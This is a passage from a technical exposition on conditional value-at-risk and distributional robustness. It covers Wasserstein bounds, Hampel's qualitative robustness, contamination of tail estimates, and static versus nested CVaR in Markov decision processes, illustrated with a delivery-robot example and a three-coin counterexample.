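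CVaR under Q ≤ w + E_Q[(ℓ − w)⁺]/α ≤ w + E_P[(ℓ − w)⁺]/α + Lε/α = CVaR under P + Lε/α.

Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, prove this for distributions of the loss itself, where L = 1. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) gives a worst case that reaches the bound exactly. In that case, each loss in the worst share α rises by ε/α and the other losses stay the same. The Wasserstein distance between the original and shifted distributions is α × ε/α = ε, and CVaR rises by ε/α, provided the range of possible losses is wide enough to allow the increase.

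At α = 0.10, a small displacement can therefore move CVaR ten times as far as it can move the mean. A low CVaR also gives little information about L, the maximum rate at which the loss changes as the shelf moves. Suppose L is 50 per centimetre on the near route and 1 per centimetre on the far route, and both routes start with a mean loss of 10 and a CVaR of 80. If the shelf moves by 2 cm on average, the mean rises to at most 110 on the near route and 12 on the far one, while CVaR rises to at most 1,080 on the near route and 100 on the far one. The original CVaR of 80 still bounds the mean after small displacements, because it is 70 above the original mean. That gap is enough for an average displacement of 70 cm on the far route but only 1.4 cm on the near one.

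If the loss jumps, no finite L exists. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which every data point is 0 and the loss is 1 for any positive value, so shifting the data up by any amount raises the expected loss from 0 to 1. If the loss grows with the square of the input, the worst-case expected loss is infinite at any positive radius, because a plan can move a tiny probability very far and still stay within the radius.

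Wasserstein DRO can also leave the decision unchanged. For convex losses on an unrestricted space, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that the worst-case mean equals the sample mean plus ε times the steepness of the loss. If the loss is equally steep for every decision, as in the newsvendor problem, the added term is the same for all of them, so Wasserstein DRO chooses the same decision as ordinary optimisation.

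The designer still has to choose the radius ε. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), a radius of 0 gives the ordinary sample average, and a radius as wide as the support gives classical robust optimisation, which assumes the worst possible outcome. Between these extremes, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive a radius at which the ball contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence. This radius shrinks slowly when there are many uncertain quantities, and with ten of them, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. They regard the formula as too conservative in practice and recommend cross-validation, which tries several radii on held-out data. Held-out data from the old warehouse can show how much protection the planner needs against the error from a small sample, but not how far the shelves will be out of place in the next warehouse.

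### Worst-case CVaR over a stated set

A designer who wants protection against both bad luck and a bad map can combine the two methods, by choosing the decision with the lowest CVaR under the worst distribution in an explicit set 𝒬:

min over x of max over Q in 𝒬 of CVaR of ℓ(x, Z) under Q.

The share α then represents aversion to bad days, and 𝒬 represents doubt about the model. If 𝒬 is a Wasserstein ball of radius ε, the worst-case CVaR is at most the nominal CVaR plus Lε/α, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. This gives the planner a reason to avoid decisions whose losses change sharply when conditions change.

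Combining 𝒬 with CVaR adds something new only if 𝒬 is a different kind of set from CVaR's own. Suppose 𝒬 allows any likelihood ratio up to 2. CVaR at α = 0.10 allows a further factor of 10, so together they allow exactly the ratios up to 20. The result is CVaR at α = 0.05, which is 110 for the robot.

Lotfi and Zenios (2016), in *Equivalence of robust VaR and CVaR optimization*, use sets of distributions with a given mean and covariance, and then let the mean and covariance vary too. The robot's losses have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 30.3. Over all distributions with these two values, the worst-case CVaR at α = 0.10 is about 101. The worst distribution puts a tenth of the probability on a single loss of about 101, which does not occur on the map, and the rest near zero. Because the whole tail lies at one loss, worst-case VaR equals worst-case CVaR, which helps to explain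 why Lotfi and Zenios find that both measures lead to the same convex program. Their review also describes earlier versions that vary the probabilities of fixed scenarios, the scenarios themselves, or both. Varying the scenarios covers the case in which the robot starts to carry medical equipment and a crash causes a larger loss.

A poorly chosen outer set can make the worst-case CVaR useless. Jin and colleagues place a second divergence ball around the nominal model to admit heavier tails than CVaR's own set allows. With a Kullback-Leibler ball, the worst-case CVaR is finite if the nominal losses are normal but infinite if they are log-normal, because the ball then contains distributions with tails so heavy that their CVaR is infinite. Jin and colleagues design other divergences to fit each combination of risk measure and nominal tail.

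Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested the Wasserstein version on a simulated market with ten assets. They minimized the mean loss plus ten times CVaR at α = 0.20, training on 30, 300 or 3,000 samples, with 200 runs of each. As the radius grew, performance on new data improved up to a critical radius and then worsened. At large radii the method spread the money equally over all ten assets, regardless of the data. The new data came from the same distribution as the training data, so the experiment supports the method as protection against a small sample but doesn't test it under a shift.

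*Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (Han, Vahs and Tumova, 2025) does test a shift. It simulates an underwater robot that must reach a target without hitting a moving object. The robot represents its belief about the object's position as a set of samples. Each sample gives a safety margin, which is the distance between the robot and the object, and the loss here is the negative of that margin. The controller follows its intended command as closely as it can while keeping a bound on the tail risk at or below zero.

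The CVaR bound corrects for the limited number of samples and separately allows for shift. The allowance, ℓ, is the most by which the true probability of a loss at or above any level can exceed the estimated one, and it must be smaller than α. The bound has to move a share ℓ of the probability to the worst possible loss. (The published formula subtracts ℓ from the sampling correction, which looks like a sign error because it would make the bound less cautious.) If no loss in the warehouse can exceed 1,000, and α = 0.10 and ℓ = 0.05, then half of the tail lies at 1,000 and CVaR rises from 80 to 555. This covers the dock without adding it to the map, but the designer has to know the maximum loss.

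In runs without a deliberate shift, using 1,000 samples, a bound on the mean led to 70 collisions in 100 runs, against 2 for VaR and 1 for CVaR. The CVaR controller was also the most conservative, and in 10 runs it failed to reach the target within the time limit. Han and colleagues then made the object move 20% faster than the controller assumed. Adding the shift allowance to the VaR bound reduced collisions from 11 to 1 in 100 runs. They don't report this test for CVaR. For VaR, the allowance only replaces α with α − ℓ, so with their values of α = 0.10 and ℓ = 0.09, the robust controller was an ordinary VaR controller at α = 0.01. The result is good evidence that extra caution helped with this shift, but it doesn't show that the caution had to come from a separate set of shifts.

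### Widening the nominal model instead

Someone who prefers plain CVaR can make a similar reply. The modeler can add the dock if the map omits it, and can add noise to the shelf's position if the map gives it too precisely. Once the nominal model covers the possibilities that matter, a lower α protects against errors in their probabilities.

Suppose the designer adds a stress scenario in which the robot falls from the dock, with a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 1,000, and reduces the probability of an on-time delivery to 0.69. CVaR at α = 0.10 is now (10 + 4 + 3.5)/0.10 = 175. The theorem covers dock falls up to ten times as frequent as the scenario assumes, including the shift to 10%, where the expected loss is 109. To cover the shift to 25%, where the expected loss is 257.5, the designer needs α = 0.04, which gives a CVaR of 362.5.

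Adding noise has a similar effect. If the shelf's position has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the robot hits the shelf on about 16% of deliveries along the near route. Crashes then fill the worst tenth of outcomes, so CVaR at α = 0.10 rises from 80 to 200. On the far route it stays at 80. Kuhn and colleagues list formal counterparts of this, including smoothed divergences and sets that combine a divergence with a transport distance, which let probability move a short distance as well as increase or decrease where it already is.

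So the reply answers the objections about support and about equal distributions if the designer thinks of the right scenario and the right noise. But the other side wants to put this same knowledge in the uncertainty set. A standard deviation of 1 cm is a judgement about how far shelves move, much like a Wasserstein radius. The designer gains a simpler calculation, since the planner can keep using an ordinary CVaR program.

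Lowering α can make the planner much more cautious. At α = 0.04, it would prefer a route with a guaranteed loss of 350 to the original route, whose mean loss is 10 on the original map and 20 with the stress scenario added. This α protects against every reweighting that makes outcomes up to 25 times as likely, including an increase in ordinary crashes that the designer may have good reason to rule out. An explicit set of shifts could let only the probability of a dock fall vary.

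The estimate also comes to depend on very little data. The invented scenario contributes 250 of the 362.5, and its probability of 0.01 is an assumption. The rest depends on the worst few deliveries in the log. For 95% confidence, Han and colleagues' CVaR bound needs a number of samples that grows with 1/α², from 150 at α = 0.10 to about 15,000 at α = 0.01. Anderson and colleagues point out that when α is below 1/N, the CVaR estimated from N samples is just the largest loss in the sample.

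They show in a small simulation that this can lead to worse decisions even for someone who cares only about the worst case. The loss is 6x² + ξ, where x is the decision and ξ is random noise between −5 and 5, so the best choice is x = 0. They tried 100 values of x with 2,000 samples at each and repeated the experiment 200 times. The largest sampled loss was erratic and was often lowest at the wrong x, whereas CVaR at α = 0.05 gave much better estimates. The example favours CVaR because the noise is the same at every x, so both measures have the same true minimum. If some decisions have worse extremes than others, a larger α can hide the difference.

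## The view that tail-risk measures are themselves fragile

People who hold this third view consider CVaR's dependence on the rarest losses a fault in the measure itself, whether or not the designer adds a set of shifts. A few false or missing records can greatly change the estimate and therefore the decision.

Bank regulators have had to weigh this complaint. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, moved its market-risk rules from VaR towards expected shortfall, as banks usually call CVaR. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, compare VaR at α = 0.01 with expected shortfall at α = 0.025, the levels in the Committee's 2016 document. For normally distributed losses with mean zero, the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. If the chance of a loss above x falls as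 1/x², expected shortfall is about 26% larger than VaR. So the change matters most for heavy-tailed losses, whose tails are also the hardest to estimate.

Regulators have chosen different measures. Wang, in *Robustness issues on risk measures*, lists Basel IV as using both VaR and expected shortfall, the European Union's insurance rules (Solvency II) as using VaR, and the Swiss Solvency Test as using expected shortfall. Wang's slides *Robustness of risk measures in aggregation* report two objections from critics of expected shortfall: it is harder than VaR to check against later losses, and it is "not robust, whereas VaR is". The second objection comes from statistics, where "robust" has an exact meaning.

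### Hampel's test

In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) compute VaR and expected shortfall from 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio, supplied by Société Générale. At α = 0.01, VaR is $8.887 million and expected shortfall is $9.291 million. Adding one scenario with a $20 million loss raises expected shortfall by about 12%, and a larger loss raises it further, without limit. VaR can rise no higher than the tenth-largest of the original losses.

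The general property is qualitative robustness, which the statistician Frank Hampel introduced. An estimator has it at a distribution F if, for every tolerance η > 0, there are a δ > 0 and a sample size n₀ such that

d(F, G) ≤ δ implies d(law of the estimate under F, law of the estimate under G) ≤ η for all n ≥ n₀.

The law of an estimate is its distribution over repeated samples. The distance d between two distributions F and G is the Lévy distance, the smallest s for which F(x − s) − s ≤ G(x) ≤ F(x + s) + s at every x, where F(x) and G(x) are the probabilities of a value of at most x. Moving 1% of the data to any value changes the distribution by at most 0.01 in this distance.

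CVaR fails the test for that reason. If a share ε of the data moves to a loss M, CVaR rises by roughly εM/α, and M can be arbitrarily large while the distance stays at or below ε. The ordinary mean fails in the same way. VaR passes if only one threshold marks off the worst share α. The robot's VaR at α = 0.10 doesn't meet this condition, because any threshold between 10 and 50 marks off the worst 10%. If damaged parcels rise from 8% to 8.1% of deliveries, VaR jumps from 10 to 50, while CVaR stays at 80.

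Cont and colleagues show that the failure extends well beyond CVaR. They consider measures that average VaR over all levels u, with some weight φ(u) at each level:

risk = ∫₀¹ φ(u) VaR_u du.

CVaR has φ(u) = 1/α for u below α and zero above it. A measure of this form is coherent only if φ never increases with u, so that a worse outcome never has less weight than a better one. It is qualitatively robust only if φ is zero near u = 0, so that the most extreme losses have no weight. No measure of this form can be both coherent and qualitatively robust, because a φ that met both conditions would be zero everywhere, and the weights must add up to 1.

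The obvious fix is to leave out the worst losses and average VaR between two levels, α₁ and α₂. For the robot with α₁ = 0.01 and α₂ = 0.10, this gives (0.01 × 200 + 0.08 × 50)/0.09, or about 67, instead of 80. The trimmed measure is robust in Hampel's sense but not coherent. Cont and colleagues add that if α₁ is below 1/n, for a sample of n losses, the trimmed estimate is hard to tell from ordinary CVaR, even though CVaR is not robust in that sense.

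The estimation method also matters. Many banks fit a distribution to their losses and compute VaR or CVaR from the fit. Cont and colleagues derive how fast each estimate changes when a tiny share of new data is added at a loss of size z.

| Method | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the data | Bounded | Grows in proportion to z |
| Fitted Laplace distribution | Grows in proportion to z | Grows in proportion to z |
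| Fitted normal distribution | Grows with z² | Grows with z² |

The normal fit is the least stable because its standard deviation depends on the squares of the losses. A bank that calculates VaR from a fitted normal distribution can therefore get a less stable figure than one that averages its worst recorded losses.

### A small share of bad data

An exact formula shows how much damage a given amount of contamination does. Suppose that a share ε of the data, smaller than α, is replaced by a loss M larger than any other. The remaining share 1 − ε is clean. The worst share α of the whole then contains all the false records and a further α − ε from the worst clean ones. As a fraction of the clean data, that is (α − ε)/(1 − ε). Hence

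contaminated CVaR = [εM + (α − ε) × clean CVaR at level (α − ε)/(1 − ε)] / α.

Take α = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, and let the clean data follow the robot's table. The clean level is 0.04/0.99, or about 0.0404, and CVaR at that level is about 124.3. The formula gives

(0.01 × 1,000 + 0.04 × 124.3)/0.05 = 200 + 99.4 ≈ 299.

One false record in a hundred nearly triples CVaR at α = 0.05 from its clean value of 110. The mean rises from 10 to 19.9, and VaR stays at 50. A planner that minimises CVaR prefers this route to one with a certain loss of 200 when the data are clean, but switches to the certain loss when the false record is included.

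Each extra unit of M adds ε to the mean and ε/α to CVaR, which here is 20 times as much. This factor of 1/α is the cap on likelihood ratios in the dual theorem, so the weighting that guards against more frequent crashes also magnifies the error from a faulty sensor. (Outliers in machine-learning data pose the same problem on a larger scale.)

### Choosing a decision from a short record

When a planner uses data to make choices, missing records can do as much harm as false ones. In *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization* (2009), published in 2011 as *Conditional value-at-risk in portfolio optimization: Coherent but fragile*, Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn study investors who choose portfolios by minimising estimated CVaR, alone or together with the mean return. They find the resulting portfolios unreliable because optimisation aggravates estimation errors, and heavier tails make the problem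 worse.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot can choose from 20 routes, all with the loss distribution in the table, and has a separate log of 100 deliveries for each. Each log has about a 13% chance of containing no crash, and a crash-free log lowers the estimated CVaR at α = 0.10 from 80 to about 42. The chance that at least one of the 20 logs is crash-free is about 94%, so a planner that minimises CVaR will usually pick a route with such a log and report a figure near 42 or below. A planner that minimises the mean also underestimates the loss, but by less, with an estimate of about 6 instead of 10.

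More data reduces the error, but slowly if the tail is heavy. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + λ is at most some constant K, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this amounts to a finite variance. Smaller values allow heavier tails. For a single decision, they bound the error of the estimated CVaR by

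(2/α) K^(1/(1+λ)) (log(2/δ)/n)^(λ/(1+λ))

with probability at least 1 − δ.

| λ | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 0.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| 0.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times as much |

They also prove that no method can have a better rate for every distribution that meets the condition. The exponent comes from the heavy tail and applies to an ordinary mean too, but CVaR adds the factor 1/α.

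The bound depends only on the logarithm of 1/δ, which looks too favourable for the plain estimate. Losses can satisfy the moment condition and still have a 0.2% chance of including a huge value in the sample, which would push the estimate past the limit stated for 99.9% confidence. Capping the losses prevents this, and Mulumudi and colleagues give a separate bound for a capped estimator. The cap rises with the sample size, so its effect on the estimate fades.

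In their sharpest result, they construct a heavy-tailed distribution and two decisions, one with a strictly lower true CVaR. With probability at least about n^(−λ), up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, adding or removing one observation from a sample of size n can reverse the choice between them. One observation can also reverse a close choice between two ordinary means, although they present this as a weakness that ordinary training doesn't share. The chance that a heavy-tailed sample of size n contains a loss as large as n is also roughly n^(−λ), and one such loss moves the mean by about 1. The construction proves that nobody can rule out such reversals under these conditions, but not that they are common in practice.

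CVaR does have an extra source of instability in its threshold, VaR. Mulumudi and colleagues show that a small change in the distribution moves the threshold only a little if plenty of probability lies near it. When hardly any does, a tiny change can move the threshold a long way, as with the robot's jump from 10 to 50. Since only losses above the threshold affect the gradient in training, such a jump can change which examples determine the decision.

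Their repair for bad data combines capping with a method called median-of-means. They divide the sample into blocks. Within each block they average the excess loss over the threshold w, with large values capped. The median of these block averages then replaces the overall average in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, and they minimise over the threshold and the decision as before. For example, ten false records in a log of 1,000 deliveries can reach at most 10 of 25 blocks, so the median can't exceed the highest clean block average. With a share ε of corrupted records, the error is at most of order

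(1/α) [ (K d log n / n)^(λ/(1+λ)) + (Kε)^(λ/(1+λ)) ],

where d measures how many different decisions are available. Collecting more data doesn't reduce the second term, but that term doesn't depend on the size of the false losses either. The guarantee assumes that whatever corrupted the records did so without regard to their contents.

A median can also discard real disasters. Suppose the log of 1,000 deliveries contains no false records and the designer divides it into 50 blocks of 20. About two-thirds of the blocks contain no crash, so at w = 50 the median excess is zero and the estimated CVaR at α = 0.05 is at most 50, while the correct figure is 110. Larger blocks avoid this, but there are fewer of them, so fewer false records can corrupt half. Mulumudi and colleagues concede that their procedure cannot be used directly when a decision has many parameters, which rules out most modern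 classifiers.

### When an uncertainty set makes the tail heavier

One response to a poorly estimated tail is to compute the worst-case CVaR over an explicit set of shifted distributions. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, examines how much this inflates CVaR as α becomes very small. If the set contains distributions with heavier tails than the nominal model, the worst-case CVaR can grow much faster than the nominal CVaR as α falls.

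For exponential losses with mean 1, CVaR is 1 + log(1/α). By the Wasserstein bound from the previous section, a ball of radius 0.1 adds 0.1/α to this in the worst case.

| α | Nominal CVaR | Worst-case CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 15.6 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 107.9 |

At α = 0.001, almost all of the worst-case figure comes from the choice of radius rather than the nominal model. Deo proves that this happens for every nominal tail lighter than a power law, where the worst case grows faster than any power of the nominal CVaR. For a power-law tail, the worst case grows like a fixed power of the nominal CVaR, with an exponent above 1.

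Divergence balls inflate the tail less if the divergence grows polynomially with the likelihood ratio, as the chi-square divergence does. Under a power-law tail, the worst case still grows at least as fast as the nominal CVaR raised to some power greater than 1. Under a lighter tail, the worst case exceeds the nominal CVaR by at least a constant factor. The two cases differ because a chi-square ball can raise an event's probability from about α² to about α, so the worst case at level α resembles the nominal tail at level α². For exponential losses, this roughly doubles CVaR when α is very small.

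Deo's alternative uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that extrapolates tails beyond the data. He estimates the tail at a less extreme level, where there are enough observations, and extends it to the level of interest. He then places a divergence ball around this new nominal model, using a divergence that grows faster than any polynomial so that the ball excludes heavier tails. For light tails, the ratio of the worst-case CVaR to the true CVaR then tends to 1. For power-law tails, only the ratio of their logarithms tends to 1, so the worst case may still be wrong by a large factor. In tests on Danish fire losses and stock returns, his method was much less conservative than the standard sets without understating the risk.

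Whether the standard sets inflate risk too much depends on how well the designer knows the shape of the tail. If the true tail is heavier than the nominal one, some of the inflation is justified. Deo's set avoids this inflation by relying on the estimated tail shape, which comes from the same scarce extreme observations as the other estimates in this section.

### A test that allows for tails

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, reply that Hampel's test of qualitative robustness is wrong for measuring risk. Distributions with bounded losses can come arbitrarily close in the Lévy distance to any distribution, however heavy its tail. A measure that passes the test must therefore give nearly the same number to a portfolio with limited losses and to one with a small chance of ruin. *Law-invariant risk measures* (2014)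 also argues that a qualitatively robust measure could not distinguish between different tails. Krätschmer and colleagues say the financial crisis showed how dangerous it is to miss such differences.

They also object to the test's two classes, "robust" and "not robust", since the second contains the ordinary mean along with every coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses. Their alternative changes what counts as a small error. They add a second term to the distance between two distributions μ and ν:

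d_ψ(μ, ν) = d(μ, ν) + |E_μ[ψ] − E_ν[ψ]|.

Here d is the Prohorov distance, which is closely related to the Lévy distance, and ψ is a function such as |x|^p that grows with the size of the loss. They also compare only distributions whose tails, weighted by ψ, shrink at a common rate. A measure's index of qualitative robustness is then 1/p, where p is the smallest exponent for which the measure is finite for every loss with a finite p-th moment.

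CVaR is finite whenever the mean is, so its index is 1, the same as the mean's and the highest possible for a convex risk measure. The mean plus a multiple of the downside standard deviation has an index of 1/2. Entropic risk is infinite for any power-law loss, and its index is 0. On this scale, CVaR is as robust as a measure can be while still accounting for the size of extreme losses.

Krätschmer and colleagues answer the claim that CVaR has no statistical robustness, but their result doesn't help with a faulty sensor. Replacing 1% of the robot's data with losses of 1,000 moves the mean by 9.9, so with ψ(x) = |x| the new distribution is at least 9.9 away from the old one. Under the refined test, this is not a small error, so the estimate need not be stable. The moment condition in Mulumudi and colleagues works similarly. If the contaminated data must satisfy it, then εM^(1+λ) ≤ K, so εM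 is at most K^(1/(1+λ)) ε^(λ/(1+λ)). This bound goes to zero with ε, and CVaR becomes stable because the condition already excludes the worst records.

### Robustness after optimisation

Embrechts and colleagues raise a different objection to the case for VaR. Cont and colleagues compare the two measures on the same portfolio, but a bank chooses its portfolio knowing which measure the regulator will apply. Embrechts and colleagues therefore call a measure robust against optimisation if some position that is optimal under the bank's model has nearly the same measured risk under every sufficiently similar model.

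VaR fails this test badly. Suppose the only possible loss on a route is 200, from a crash with a modelled probability of 0.049. At α = 0.05, the route's VaR is 0 and its CVaR is 196. If the true probability is 0.051, both are 200. A planner that minimises VaR has a reason to look for routes like this, because a disaster with a probability just below α doesn't affect VaR. Embrechts and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of problems with continuous distributions, every position that minimises VaR has a jump like this exactly at the threshold.

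The paper's main illustration is an investor whose underlying loss X exceeds x with probability x^(−θ), for x ≥ 1. The investor believes that θ is 5 and may retain any part of each loss, subject to a budget. By the paper's formula, the position that minimises VaR at α = 0.01 keeps a loss of about 0.73 in the best 99% of cases and the entire loss in the worst 1%. If θ is really 4.9, the investor keeps the entire loss in slightly more than 1% of cases, and VaR jumps from 0.73 to about 2.56. The position that minimises expected shortfall at α = 0.025 keeps a loss of about 0.80 in nearly every case, and its expected shortfall barely changes. In simulations where the investor estimates θ from data, the average error is large for VaR and tiny for expected shortfall.

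Embrechts and colleagues prove that two broad classes of convex risk measures, one of which includes expected shortfall, are robust against optimisation under mild continuity conditions. They consider this a strong argument against VaR in regulation. The argument is strong at least where banks can shape their losses around a threshold, which is harder for a bank restricted to a few standard assets.

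This result is compatible with the finding of Lim and colleagues that CVaR portfolios are fragile, because CVaR can change continuously and still change a lot. On the robot's route, CVaR at α = 0.10 rises smoothly from 42 to 80 as the crash probability goes from 0 to 0.02. A log of 100 deliveries is too short to rule out an error of 0.02 in the crash probability.

The results differ in which error they consider and in what has to remain stable.

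| Source | Error | What should change little | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cont and colleagues | A few records take any value | The estimate | VaR usually passes, CVaR fails |
| Krätschmer and colleagues | Small errors that don't alter the tail much | The estimate | CVaR passes |
| Lim and colleagues | Too little data | The chosen portfolio | CVaR is unreliable |
| Mulumudi and colleagues | One observation more or less | The chosen decision | CVaR can fail under heavy tails |
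| Embrechts and colleagues | A slightly wrong model | The risk of the chosen position | VaR fails, CVaR generally passes |

All five concern statistical robustness or something close to it, whereas Deo's result concerns distributional robustness, specifically how high a worst-case bound becomes. A bank that measures a fixed portfolio from unreliable records has good reason to prefer VaR or a trimmed average. If banks will optimise against the measure, however, their regulator has good reason to prefer expected shortfall, provided someone checks the largest records by hand.

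## Does the equivalence survive decisions made in sequence?

The dual theorem treats a complete delivery as a single outcome. A planner that uses an MDP has a transition probability for every move, and many of its map's errors are in those probabilities. For example, the wheels may slip more often on a stretch of floor than the map implies. CVaR protects against these errors only if the theorem's cap on how much more probable a whole delivery can become corresponds to some limit on the errors at each step.

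The correspondence depends on how the planner applies CVaR. A planner using static CVaR applies the measure once, to the total loss of a run, while one using nested CVaR reapplies it at each step to the remaining loss.

### One budget for the whole run

Chow and colleagues proposed an equivalence for static CVaR. Fix the policy, so that the MDP becomes a chain of states x₀, x₁, …, x_T with known transition probabilities. An imaginary adversary multiplies the probability of the transition at step t by a factor δ_t(x_t | x_{t−1}). The altered probabilities out of each state must still add up to 1, and along every run the factors must satisfy

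δ₁(x₁ | x₀) × δ₂(x₂ | x₁) × … × δ_T(x_T | x_{T−1}) ≤ 1/α.

According to Proposition 1 of the paper, the largest expected loss this adversary can cause is the static CVaR at level α. The adversary has one budget for the whole run. At α = 0.10, it can make one transition ten times as probable, or two transitions on the same run about 3.2 times as probable each. Chow and colleagues conclude that a planner can guard against both chance and model error with a single objective.

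In their proof, multiplying the factors along a run gives one likelihood ratio for that run, which is at most 1/α and averages 1 under the nominal model. The adversary can therefore only reweight whole runs in ways the dual theorem allows. The proof then replaces the maximum over the adversary's choices with the maximum over all allowed reweightings, which is CVaR.

That replacement also requires the converse, that every allowed reweighting of runs is a product of factors that depend only on the step and the previous state, but many reweightings are not.

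### Three coins

Suppose a run consists of three tosses of a fair coin. The state is the face of the latest toss, each head costs 1, and α = 0.5. Four of the eight equally likely runs have at least two heads, with losses of 3, 2, 2 and 2, so CVaR is 2.25. Since these four runs have exactly half the total probability, only one altered distribution has an expected loss of 2.25. It gives each of the four a probability of 1/4 and the other runs zero.

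Under that distribution, the third coin is fair after two heads but always lands heads after a tail followed by a head. The previous state is a head in both cases, so no factor that depends only on the step and the previous state can produce both behaviours. An adversary restricted to such factors can raise the expected loss to at most 2.125. It can reach this value, for example, by making the first coin land heads with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 2/3 after a head and 1 after a tail. The third coin is then fair after a head and always lands heads after a tail.

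Proposition 1 is therefore false as worded. CVaR is still a valid upper bound on the expected loss that a memoryless adversary can cause within the budget, but it isn't the smallest one, and the difference can change a decision. Given a choice between tossing the coins and accepting a certain loss of 2.2, a planner that minimises CVaR would accept the loss, while a planner that minimises the worst case described in the proposition would toss the coins.

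The equality returns if the adversary's factors may depend on the whole history of the run. Let ξ be any allowed reweighting of runs, and let E[ξ | h_t] be its nominal average over all runs that begin with the history h_t. Set

δ_t(x_t | h_{t−1}) = E[ξ | h_t] / E[ξ | h_{t−1}].

Averaging the numerator over the next state gives the denominator, so the altered probabilities add up to 1. When the factors along a run are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the next denominator and only ξ remains. (If a denominator is zero, the altered model never reaches that history, and any valid factor will do.)

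Some worst reweighting ξ depends on a run only through its total loss. If the policy uses only the step, the state and the loss so far, then E[ξ | h_t] also depends only on these, and the adversary doesn't need the rest of the history. Adding the running loss to the state therefore makes Proposition 1 hold as originally worded. In the coin example, the worst-case third toss is fair if the first two tosses gave two heads and certain to land heads if they gave one.

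*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) extends the proposition to an agent that is unsure which MDP it faces. In the paper's first proposition, the factors depend on the state, the action and the next state but not on the history, and the proof makes the same replacement. The coin example is a special case in which the agent knows the MDP, so it is a counterexample to this version too. The second proposition uses a game in which the adversary's state includes the whole history. This removes the fault, but the game has another fault, concerning what the planner can observe.

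The repair also weakens the link with errors in a map. A wet floor is equally slippery however the delivery has gone so far, but the adversary that attains CVaR biases the third coin according to how the first two landed. The bound becomes looser as the errors more closely resemble a fixed mistake in the map.

| What the adversary may change, with a total factor of at most 2 | Worst expected number of heads |
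|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 |
| One bias shared by all three coins | 1.89 |
| A bias that depends on the step and the previous coin | 2.125 |
| A bias that depends on the whole history | 2.25 |

### How the horizon uses up the budget

Small errors that persist use up a multiplicative budget quickly. If the true probability of each transition can be up to 1.1 times the mapped probability, the product of these ratios over T steps can reach 1.1^T, and the theorem covers that case only if α is at most 1/(1.1^T).

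| Steps | Largest combined factor | α needed | Error allowed at every step if α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 10-fold |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 1.58-fold |
| 20 | 6.7 | 0.15 | 1.12-fold |
| 100 | about 13,800 | 0.00007 | 1.02-fold |

At α = 0.00007, CVaR is the average outcome over the worst 1 in about 14,000 runs. Few designers have enough data or a good enough simulator to estimate it.

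But this requirement can overstate the difficulty, because the cap must hold even on a run in which all 100 steps go wrong. Suppose the model assumes the wheels slip with probability 0.05 at each of 100 steps, the true probability is 0.055, and each slip adds 1 to the loss. The expected loss rises from 5 to 5.5, which is still well below the model's CVaR of about 9.1 at α = 0.10, so the bound holds. The theorem doesn't cover this shift at that α because the likelihood ratio exceeds 10 on runs with at least 29 slips, but such runs almost never happen.

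Over enough steps, a persistent error raises the expected loss above the CVaR bound. The extra expected loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the gap between CVaR and the mean grows only with the square root of that number. Over 10,000 steps, the same error raises the expected loss from 500 to 550, which exceeds the CVaR of about 538 at α = 0.10.

### A fresh budget at every step

Nested CVaR handles persistent errors differently. It works backwards from the end of the run. If V_{t+1} is the risk assigned to each possible next state, the risk of the present state is

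V_t(x) = loss at x + CVaR at level α of V_{t+1}(next state).

By the single-step dual theorem, this CVaR is the worst expected value of V_{t+1} over all transition probabilities that are at most 1/α times the nominal ones. The formula is therefore the equation for a robust MDP whose adversary gets a new budget at every step. Chow and colleagues credit this equivalence to Takayuki Osogami's 2012 paper on robustness and risk sensitivity in MDPs. The three-coin problem doesn't arise here, because the CVaR formula and the robust MDP both proceed one step at a time.

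Researchers call the adversary's set "rectangular" because the adversary's choice at one state and action doesn't limit its choices at others. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains that this independence makes efficient dynamic programming possible but often produces overly conservative policies, since every transition can take its worst value at once. Chow and colleagues state that solving robust MDPs without rectangularity is NP-hard in general.

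For the three coins at α = 0.5, the nested adversary can make every coin land heads. Nested CVaR is therefore 3, compared with a static CVaR of 2.25, and three heads becomes eight times as likely. Rigter gives a two-step example with four equally likely final states in which static CVaR is 3 and nested CVaR is 4. He also finds nested CVaR harder to interpret, because it compounds the risk of a bad outcome at every step instead of averaging the worst share of runs.

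But comparing nested and static CVaR at the same α can be misleading. In the example with 100 possible slips, nested CVaR at α = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, covers a 1.1-fold error at every step and gives 5.5, the true expected loss under that error. For the theorem to guarantee that static CVaR covers the same error, the planner needs α = 0.00007, which gives about 15.7.

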